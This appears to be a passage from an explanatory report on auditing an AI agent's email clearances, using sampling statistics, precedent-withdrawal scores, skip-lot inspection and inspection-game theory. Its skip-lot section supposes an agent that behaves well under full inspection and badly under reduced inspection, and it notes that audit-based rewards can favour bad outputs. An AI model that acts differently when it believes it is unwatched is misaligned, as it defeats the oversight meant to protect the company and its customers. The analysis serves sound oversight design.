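| | Reviewer catches 13.6% | Reviewer catches 89% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching at least one of 100 false clearances | 49% | 99% |
| First false clearance caught, on average | the 147th | the 22nd |
| False clearance rate that 500 audits with no errors found can't rule out | 4.4% | 0.7% |

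The last row uses the usual 95 percent confidence level. If an inattentive reviewer finds nothing wrong in 500 emails, as many as 440 of the 10,000 clearances could still be false. To interpret a clean audit, the company has to know d, which it can estimate by planting known errors.

An auditor with 500 emails and no deadline may well do better than testers clicking through prompts, so 13.6 percent could be too low for this job. But even with the better reviewer, an average of 22 false clearances have gone through by the time the audit finds its first, and the company cannot recall an email that discloses the price list. It could hold the sampled emails until the reviewer has read them, but this would stop only 4.5 percent of the false clearances, or 0.7 percent with the less attentive reviewer. An audit of this size is useful for finding out that a matcher is failing, but it does little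 to prevent individual failures.

The company can catch more false clearances with the same effort by auditing where errors are likely. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 emails have attachments, and 80 of the 100 false clearances are among them. If the better reviewer reads 400 emails with attachments and 100 without, the audit catches about 57 false clearances instead of 4 or 5. To estimate the overall rate, the company has to count each error found among the attachments as 1.25 errors (500 / 400) and each error found elsewhere as 95 (9,500 / 100). It also has to keep sampling the emails without attachments, or it would get no warning of a new problem there.

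### When to withdraw a precedent

Audit results can also show that a particular precedent is no longer reliable. Zhou and colleagues show that the obvious method, adding a point for each cleared output that turns out fine and subtracting one for each that doesn't, reacts very slowly to partial failures.

Suppose 5 percent of the outputs cleared by a precedent used to be false clearances, and a change in the company's products raises this to 25 percent. With equal points, the precedent still gains an average of half a point per audit (0.75 − 0.25), so its score keeps improving. A better score weighs each result by how much more likely it is after the change than before:

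- for a false clearance, ln(0.25 / 0.05) ≈ +1.61
- for a good one, ln(0.75 / 0.95) ≈ −0.24.

The software adds these up, resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative, and withdraws the precedent when the total passes a limit. A false clearance then counts about seven times as much as a good one.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on 156 stored items that had become unreliable when facts changed. Scores that count votes equally, modeled on the agent memory systems ExpeL and ACE, left 50 and 47 percent of these items in use at the end of the test, while the weighted score left 2 percent. On average, an item that went bad produced about 1,350 wrong answers under the equal counts and 38.5 under the weighted score.

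Zhou and colleagues' audits checked each sampled answer against the correct one, which a company can't do for most approvals. With their limit of 7 and a perfect reviewer, the weighted score would take about 31 audits to react to the rise in false clearances from 5 to 25 percent. If 5 percent of clearances are audited, there would be about 620 clearances by then, 155 of them false. With a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of errors, the score would take about 250 audits to react, even after adjusting the weights for missed errors, and there would be about 1,250 false clearances by then. For emails that could disclose prices, it makes more sense to withdraw a precedent after the first confirmed false clearance.

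### Relaxing inspection after a good record

In 1955 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, proposed skip-lot sampling, which reduces inspection for suppliers with a good record. In a common version, the buyer inspects every lot (a batch of goods) until i in a row have passed, then inspects only a random fraction f of them. If one of those fails, the buyer returns to inspecting every lot. mem7's rule resembles a plan with i = 3 and f = 0, so it never returns to full inspection.

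If each inspected lot passes with probability a, the long-run share that the buyer inspects is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)aⁱ).

Suppose a company treats each email as a lot and relaxes inspection to 5 percent of emails after 20 approvals in a row. If the agent makes no mistakes, the company ends up inspecting 5 percent of its emails. If 10 percent of the agent's emails are bad and the reviewer catches 89 percent of the bad emails inspected, failures keep triggering full inspection, and the long-run share inspected rises to 25 percent. If the reviewer catches only 13.6 percent of them, the share rises to just 6.5 percent. The company then inspects the bad agent's emails almost as rarely as a perfect agent's, and the plan stops fewer than 1 in 100 of the bad ones.

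Skip-lot sampling also assumes that quality doesn't depend on the level of inspection, which is reasonable for a stable production line. In the worst case, an AI agent would write only acceptable emails under full inspection and only bad ones under reduced inspection. With the 13.6 percent reviewer, an average of 147 bad emails would follow each run of 20 good ones, so 88 percent of all emails would be bad. With the 89 percent reviewer, 53 percent would be bad. An agent could do this only if it could tell the two phases apart, so a company should avoid revealing which one is in force.

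Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which the inspected party adapts to the inspector. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analyzed an early version in 1962, for arms control treaties. In a simple version, a violation gains the violator g if nobody catches it and costs c if somebody does. The violation doesn't pay if

pd ≥ g / (g + c).

With a 5 percent audit, c must be at least 146 times g if the reviewer catches 13.6 percent of violations, and about 21 times g if the reviewer catches 89 percent. This condition can matter even for an agent with no concept of being inspected. If a developer trains an agent on rewards that include audit results, the condition determines whether bad outputs receive more reward on average than harmless outputs that receive none.

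If a review costs k and a missed violation costs L, the inspector gains from reviewing an output only if the chance of a violation is above k / (dL). An inspector who applies this rule case by case will review less when violations become rare, which makes violating worthwhile again. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can do better by committing in advance to a fixed rate of random inspection. For an approval system, this means setting a minimum audit rate that a good record can't lower.

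The same threshold determines which outputs are too risky to check only by sampling. If reading an email costs the company $1, a leaked price list costs $10,000, and the reviewer catches 89 percent of leaks, reading every email with an attachment before it goes out is worthwhile when more than 1 in 8,900 contains the list. With the reviewer who catches 13.6 percent, the threshold is 1 in 1,360.
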